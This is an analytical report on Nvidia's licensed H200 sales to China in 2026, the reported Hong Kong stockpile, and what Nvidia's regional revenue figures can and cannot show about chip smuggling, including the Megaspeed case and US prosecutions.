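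Business Standard (2026) reported that Chinese regulators also told companies they could send H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. Hong Kong is outside the mainland's customs border, but it has little spare power or data-centre space. At 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

US export rules and Nvidia's regional table both treat Hong Kong as part of China. A chip in a Hong Kong warehouse can therefore count as a shipment to China even if it has never entered the mainland or been used.

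### Forecasts that leave China out

Nvidia has made the same assumption about China in three successive forecasts.

| Quarter to | China data-centre compute in the forecast | Hopper sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2026 | None | Under $0.89bn |
| October 2026 | None | $2.4bn |
| January 2027 | None | Not yet reported |

Nvidia's licensed H200 shipments in the July quarter were a "fraction" of what the licences allowed, and Nvidia made them after recording its charge for excess H200s. They probably came late in the quarter, because a US trade official testified to Congress in mid-July that hardly any licensed H200s had shipped by then, according to Tom's Hardware.

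On 26 August, Nvidia (2026) forecast revenue of $108.0 billion for the October quarter and said it was "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China". This statement describes only what the forecast included. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) overstates it by saying that Nvidia had "told investors to expect nothing from it". Nvidia could have left out sales it thought possible, because sales that depend on case-by-case decisions by two governments are very hard to predict, and leaving them out avoids disappointing investors if they fall through.

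Nvidia may have left sales it had already made out of its forecast for the October quarter. It published the forecast a month into the quarter, a week after the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks". Any of those chips that Nvidia delivered after 26 July belonged to the October quarter, for which the forecast assumed no such sales.

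The amount by which Nvidia beat its forecast does not show how much it sold to China either. Revenue for the October quarter was $115.8 billion, $7.8 billion more than the forecast. Hopper sales to China made up only 31% of the difference, and without them revenue would still have exceeded the top of Nvidia's forecast range, about $110.2 billion.

Nvidia's forecast for the January quarter assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China, but it may still include sales of other chips there. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, or roughly $11,700 per card. If Nvidia counts the RTX Pro 5500 as Edge Computing, as it does other workstation cards, the forecast could include billions of dollars' worth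 of these cards.

Few of the cards seem to have arrived by late October. secwatch.observer lists Edge Computing revenue of $8.2 billion for the quarter, only $1.0 billion more than in the previous quarter. If the whole increase came from this order, it would account for about 85,000 cards.

#### The halt in November

On the earnings call of 17 November, Kress said that the new forecast included no licensed Hopper products, which was the usual assumption. She also said that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Only the second statement describes Nvidia's actual shipments, and Nvidia had said nothing like it with the August forecast.

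Kress didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. The Chinese government's reluctance to approve imports is an obvious possible cause. The tariff may also have contributed, since Nvidia can sell H200s in most other countries without paying it.

Sales for the January quarter may still be above zero, because the quarter was 23 days old when Kress spoke and any licensed chips Nvidia had delivered by then will count. The halt also does not prevent H200s that Chinese companies already own from moving from Hong Kong to the mainland, so the number of H200s running there could rise for months while Nvidia's licensed sales are zero.

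### Converting $2.4 billion into chips

At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 per H200, the October quarter's sales come to

$2.4 billion ÷ $30,000 = 80,000 chips

$2.4 billion ÷ $25,000 = 96,000 chips.

Server prices in China offer a rough check on that price range. At the end of October, mainland sellers were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The earlier price was therefore around 2 million yuan (roughly $300,000), or about $37,500 per GPU, including the rest of the server and the sellers' margins. If the GPUs accounted for 70% to 80% of the server's price, each cost about $26,000 to $30,000.

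Using the newer price, which works out at about $112,000 per GPU, would be a mistake. Dividing $2.4 billion by it gives only 21,000 chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) mentions a university purchase in October that listed H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $65,000, which would give 37,000. These prices reflect a chip shortage, and the extra money goes to resellers. Nvidia couldn't raise its own price enough to recover even part of the tariff.

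The number of chips would be higher if the sales included some H20s, which are also Hopper products. If H20s made up $0.4 billion of the total, at $12,000 each, Nvidia would have sold 33,000 H20s and 67,000 to 80,000 H200s. The H20s would add little computing power, though, so 80,000 to 96,000 H200s is a better guide to what Chinese companies gained.

That gain is larger in training power than in dollars. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, with more and faster memory. By Epoch AI's measure, 80,000 to 96,000 H200s therefore match the arithmetic of about 530,000 to 640,000 H20s, which would have cost $6.4 billion to $7.7 billion at $12,000 each. Between the April 2025 and October 2026 quarters, Hopper sales to China fell by almost half in dollars, from $4.6 billion to $2.4 billion, but rose by at least 40% in training power.

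### Chips sold and chips delivered

By November, several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to one source in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. If "several" means three to five, the total is about 30,000 to 50,000 chips.

Nvidia's disclosures are consistent with a higher total. Sales were under $0.89 billion in the July quarter, and so under $3.29 billion for the July and October quarters together. That is fewer than 132,000 H200s at $25,000 per chip, or fewer than 110,000 at $30,000. At either price, at least 80,000 were sold in the October quarter.

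Nvidia had sold between 30,000 and about 100,000 more H200s under licence than the large internet companies had reportedly received on the mainland. Some of these chips may have gone to smaller buyers or been in transit on 25 October. Others were probably in Hong Kong, where regulators had been steering buyers. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* had raised that possibility even for the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent.

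So far the news reports and the company's figures fit together quite well. The trouble starts with the size of the stockpile.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. They didn't identify the owner. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion.

Licensed sales of less than $3.29 billion can't account for all 600,000 chips, because that would be under $5,500 each, less than even the low estimate of what an H200 costs to make. If every H200 that Nvidia had sold under licence were still in Hong Kong, those sales would account for at most 132,000 of the chips, leaving at least 468,000 unexplained.

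#### Stock that Nvidia hasn't sold

Nvidia may still own most of the chips, in which case its sales figures wouldn't include them. In August, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia held around 500,000 unsold H200s, most of them built for Chinese customers.

Wccftech's *China AI giants are now getting the green light*, citing Reuters, reported that initial orders from Chinese companies could exceed 400,000 H200s, with total orders of around 2 million.

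The two stockpile figures differ by about 20% once deliveries are counted, a modest gap given that both are round numbers from anonymous sources. Adding the 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August to Nvidia's 500,000 gives 520,000. If 30,000 to 50,000 had reached the mainland by November, 470,000 to 490,000 were still outside it, some belonging to Nvidia and some to its customers. The other figure is 600,000. This calculation doesn't account for any H200s that Nvidia made after August, or any of the 500,000 that it sold in other countries.

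Nvidia's inventory was large enough to include a stock of this size. At a cost of $6,250 to $12,500 each, 500,000 H200s would account for $3.1 billion to $6.3 billion of the $31.6 billion of inventory that Nvidia held on 26 July. Its H200 charge of $0.4 billion covered only a small part of their cost, which suggests that it expected to sell most of the chips somewhere.

The location is harder to explain. Nvidia needs a US licence to send H200s to Hong Kong, as it does for the mainland, and the chips must first pass through the United States for inspection. On 600,000 chips valued at $25,000 each, the tariff would be $3.75 billion. It is hard to see why Nvidia would pay that, with no prospect of recovering it, before it had buyers with permission to import the chips. Nvidia could store unsold H200s in Taiwan without paying any tariff, and could redirect them to customers in other countries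 much more easily.

#### Sales recorded under another customer or region

If an American server maker bought H200s for Tencent, the regional table would show the revenue under the United States. But Kress's $2.4 billion was for licensed products sold to China, and a licence names the Chinese company that will receive the chips, so the $2.4 billion should include this sale.

The stockpile can therefore be explained only if Nvidia sold most of the chips as ordinary exports to customers elsewhere, who later sent them to Hong Kong. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this. The missing chips would be worth about $12 billion, compared with Data Center revenue of $196.6 billion over the two quarters. Nvidia described Blackwell products as the "vast majority" of its revenue in the July quarter, but the remainder could still include several billion dollars of Hopper sales per quarter.

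The practical difficulties are much greater. Sending the chips to Hong Kong without a licence would break US law. The 468,000 H200s would also fill about 58,500 eight-chip servers, more than 60 times the number in the Singapore case against Shi Bingzhe. Smugglers would have little reason to leave that many servers in warehouses until the Chinese government approved the imports. Three people told Reuters that H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, but only in small quantities.

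#### An error in the report

Reuters' two sources for the 600,000 figure were both anonymous and might have relied on the same information. Nvidia didn't respond to Reuters' request for comment.

The number of chips may be roughly right but the location wrong. Someone who knew that Nvidia had set aside about 600,000 H200s for China, and that regulators were telling buyers to use Hong Kong, could easily have concluded that all the chips were already there. Hong Kong might then hold 100,000 or fewer, mostly bought by Chinese companies under licence, with Nvidia still holding the rest elsewhere.

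This account seems the most likely because it fits the sales figures, the Financial Times report and the licence terms. But it would mean that Reuters' sources were wrong about something they presumably had reason to know. If they were right, the main unanswered question is who paid the tariff.

### Records that would settle the question

Nvidia's 10-Q for the October quarter can provide only limited evidence of licensed H200 sales. The filing includes the China revenue line, which the results announcement omits. In the July quarter, products other than licensed Hopper chips contributed at least $6.99 billion to that line. If that amount stayed the same and every direct buyer of the licensed chips was based in China, the line would be about $9.4 billion for the October quarter.

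If companies based in China had bought all 600,000 chips directly by 25 October, the line would exceed $14 billion, even if the July quarter's Hopper sales were as high as possible. A lower figure would rule that out, but it wouldn't show whether chips remained unsold or the report was wrong. The inventory figures wouldn't either, because Nvidia breaks down its inventory by stage of production, not by product or location.

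US export records would be far more useful. Exporters must tell the government the recipient, quantity and value of each licensed shipment that leaves the country. Licensed H200s have to pass through the United States, so adding up these declarations would show how many Nvidia had legally sent to Hong Kong and the mainland.

A declared total of 600,000 chips or more would support the Reuters report and mean that most of the chips in Hong Kong had arrived before anyone bought them. A total near 100,000 would mean the rest were elsewhere or had arrived without a licence. The declarations are confidential, but the Commerce Department can consult them.

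The US government's public monthly trade statistics offer a cruder test. They don't identify Nvidia or the H200, but they give the value of computer equipment exported to Hong Kong, and an extra $15 billion within a few months would be very hard to miss.

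## Smuggled chips and the regional table

Export declarations are little help in tracking smuggled chips, because nobody declares the chips as exports to China. Smuggled chips don't normally add to Nvidia's reported China revenue either, because a resale doesn't change the region under which Nvidia recorded the original sale.

Suppose an American server maker buys $100 million of GPUs, receives the invoice in Singapore, and sells the finished servers to a cloud company in Malaysia. Someone then moves them to Shanghai without a licence. The $100 million belongs under Singapore if the table uses billing location, or under the United States if it uses customer headquarters, just as if the servers had stayed in Malaysia. Even if a court later confirmed the diversion, Nvidia would have no reason to correct the table, since an American company did buy the chips.

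The China line includes diverted chips only if Nvidia classifies its direct customer as Chinese. Even then, the line rises by the same amount whether the servers stay in Malaysia or go on to China.

China revenue can also fall while smuggling increases, because restricting a legal chip gives buyers a reason to look for smuggled ones. Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China fell from $9.66 billion in the April quarter of 2025 to $3.99 billion in the July quarter, after the H20 licence requirement took effect. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July.

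### Estimates of smuggled volume

The most widely cited estimate of chip smuggling comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

CNAS simulated two routes to China. In one, companies buy small lots from resellers in other countries. In the other, cloud companies buy in bulk from server makers or chip makers and send part of the hardware on. The researchers took order sizes and other inputs from news reports where they could, and ran the model many times, varying the values they didn't know. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS considered that figure unreliable, and sellers have a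 reason to exaggerate.

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two calculations:

- The first starts with allegations of diversion in court cases and news reports, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected. The median result is about 530,000.
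- The second multiplies the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the amount each sells, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median result is about 700,000.

The largest uncertainty in the first calculation is the detection rate. Epoch AI uses a central value of 25% for the share of smuggling that journalists and investigators have found, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. Its range is 10% to 80%, so this assumption alone could change the answer by a factor of eight.

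Epoch AI also compares its figures with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk by number of chips.

| Estimate | Year covered | Median | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |

The medians are fairly close, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of CNAS's model for its dealer calculation. Two cases, involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for 89% of the total in Epoch AI's list of allegations.

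None of these estimates includes chips that Chinese companies use lawfully in other countries.

### Testing whether the table could reveal smuggling

At an assumed $30,000 per chip, CNAS's central estimate comes to

140,000 × $30,000 = $4.2 billion,

or about 3% of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, values the same 140,000 chips at $5–7 billion, which is $36,000 to $50,000 each. The top of that range matches a reported smuggling deal in which 2,400 H100s changed hands for $120 million. For comparison with Nvidia's accounts, $30,000 is more suitable, because smugglers' markups and the rest of the server add nothing to Nvidia's revenue.

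Spread evenly over the year, $4.2 billion is $1.05 billion, or 35,000 chips, a quarter. That flow would stand out in the regional table only if it were larger than the usual quarterly changes.

| Line of the regional table | Change in revenue | Equivalent in chips at $30,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore, billing basis, average quarterly change from April 2024 to July 2025 | $1.8bn | 59,000 |
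| United States, headquarters basis, April to July quarter of 2026 | $3.7bn | 123,000 |
| Taiwan, headquarters basis, April to July quarter of 2026 | $15.0bn | 500,000 |

CNAS's central estimate is smaller than any of these changes, even if all the smuggled chips were recorded in a single line and the entire trade started in one quarter. Smuggling at a steady rate would cause no change after that quarter. In practice, the chips probably came from many sellers with different headquarters and invoice addresses, so each line would include only part of the flow.

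Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is twice as large, at $2.1 billion a quarter. That is 4.5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025, still well within the normal variation in revenue for a company growing this fast.

Smuggling might stand out in the "other" line of the headquarters table, which was only $1.28 billion in the July 2026 quarter. If a new cloud company based in Malaysia bought 20,000 GPUs directly from Nvidia for $600 million, that line would grow by almost half. Analysts would notice the jump, but they couldn't tell whether the chips had stayed in Malaysia. The customer would also be too small for Nvidia to have to disclose it separately.

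The table can rule out some extreme cases. The 772,000 chips at the top of CNAS's range would be worth $23.2 billion, almost as much as the $23.7 billion that Nvidia billed to Singapore in fiscal 2025. Smugglers can't have obtained that many through Singapore invoices alone, because American companies placed a large share of those orders. But if the sales had been spread across every region, they would have made up 18% of Nvidia's revenue and looked like ordinary growth. Ruling out that possibility would require a list of what Nvidia's legitimate customers had bought and installed.

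### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, was once part of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026) cites a New York Times figure of at least $4.8 billion for purchases by a Megaspeed affiliate.

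The suspicion rests largely on a subtraction. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, which leaves

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs

unaccounted for. At the average import value of about $33,800 per GPU, they were worth $1.7 billion.

The missing chips were not necessarily smuggled. Some may have been in warehouses or arrived after the inspections. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the 136,000 includes those chips and the inspections took place before they arrived, they explain about a third of the gap. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 reached China.

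Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything in place. The following month it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but didn't say how many chips it had found. Bloomberg later reported that Nvidia had undercounted the chips its partners sold to Megaspeed by 50,000, and that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia claimed to have visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. If Nvidia had compared its inspection results with the low count, it could have concluded that nothing was missing even though import records listed far more chips.

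#### The halt in sales

Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from parts and replacements that the Commerce Department later allowed. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that it stopped after Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia staff inspect some boxed equipment (IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026)). Huang said in written testimony that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up in Shanghai.

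The November 2025 imports came five months after the halt. They may have come through a server maker, since other companies can still sell to a customer after Nvidia stops.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). In November 2026 it hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Revenue figures cannot show whether the 50,000 chips are missing, but a full count by serial number could.

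#### Current status

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to sell US technology to these companies, and the department will normally refuse it. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that any diversion occurred. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop sales of chips made outside the United States, but the department insists that it does.

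Singapore's police are still investigating Megaspeed, and Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

#### Megaspeed's purchases in the table

Megaspeed's reported suppliers are Nvidia and the server maker Aivres. On the headquarters basis, Nvidia's direct sales to Megaspeed belong in the "other" line, while sales through Aivres belong wherever Nvidia considers Aivres to be based. On the billing basis, Nvidia's 99% statement implies that direct Megaspeed orders could account for only a little of the Singapore line in the first half of fiscal 2026.

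The $4.6 billion is about 1.4% of Nvidia's $339 billion in revenue between late January 2023 and October 2025. That share overstates Megaspeed's importance to Nvidia's accounts, because the import value includes server parts from other companies. The 50,000 unaccounted-for GPUs come to about 0.5% of the same revenue. The table would look much the same whether they were all in Malaysia or all in China.

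### US prosecutions

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people tied to Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US AI technology to China. One has pleaded guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers as having reached China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the servers ordered under the scheme went there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reached China in total.

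Epoch AI's list includes three smaller US cases from 2025 without dollar values, so the table uses assumed prices of $30,000 per H100-class chip and $10,000 per A100.

| US case | Chips | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro employees and associates | About 80,000 | $2.5bn alleged |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | About $53m |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | About $48m |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | About $4m |
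| Total | About 84,000 | About $2.6bn |

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is 466,000 chips, or $14.0 billion at $30,000 each. The prosecutions therefore cover about 19% of the estimated value, or between 8% and 41% across Epoch AI's 90% interval. Those percentages are somewhat too high, because the $2.5 billion includes complete servers.

This comparison can't confirm the estimate, because Epoch AI used the same cases to produce it. But it does show that the value of prosecutions at any one time is a poor guide to the scale of smuggling. The three 2025 cases were worth about $0.1 billion in total. A single indictment in March 2026, over servers that had left Super Micro long before, raised the total to 25 times that amount.

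Cases outside the United States add less. Singapore's fraud case, which prosecutors there valued at $390 million, would raise the total by 15%.

Even a scheme as large as the one alleged in the Super Micro case would be hard to see in the regional table. Super Micro is American, and Nvidia's revenue from customers based in the United States was $77.5 billion in fiscal 2025. If Nvidia had received the scheme's full $2.5 billion in that one year, it would have been about 3% of that revenue.

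### Nvidia's position and its critics

In 2025, Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that Nvidia's systems were too large to smuggle, since a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. After the Super Micro charges, Senators Warren and Jim Banks questioned whether remarks like these had influenced officials deciding on licences for sales to China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The size argument was weak because Nvidia's customers also sell Blackwell chips in much smaller servers. The Financial Times found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most widely available model on China's black market.

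Nvidia's more recent defence is narrower. In his December 2026 testimony, Huang said he believed the company had never knowingly supplied restricted chips to a buyer that was sending them on to China. This could be true even if Epoch AI's highest estimate were correct, because the claim is about what Nvidia believed about its customers, and many smuggled chips pass through companies that Nvidia doesn't sell to.

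Critics reply that Nvidia should have asked more questions. Tim Teter, its general counsel, told two House committees on 2 December that the company's review of Megaspeed as a prospective customer had found no red flags. A committee aide had just said that Megaspeed had no reported revenue and that its new owner appeared to be a shell company. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the executives' testimony gave the impression that nobody was in charge of export controls at Nvidia.

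Nvidia had by then reorganised its compliance work. In November 2026 its board set up a standing committee on national security and export controls, and the company's trade compliance teams now report directly to it (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*). Nvidia also created two senior compliance posts. These changes might improve its checks on direct customers. They will do less about servers that change hands several times after Nvidia has been paid, unless it also requires server makers and distributors to check their own buyers, as CNAS recommends.

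Teter also defended Nvidia's inability to locate chips after selling them, comparing the chips to Dell laptops and Toyota trucks. If Nvidia doesn't know where its chips are, it couldn't produce a reliable table of their final locations even if accounting rules required one. In 2025, CNAS proposed a more direct solution: software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip isn't in China. The US government could then require regular proof as a condition of exporting chips to other countries. Huang told senators that Nvidia had deployed technology to help detect smuggling and needed to work with the government to curb it.
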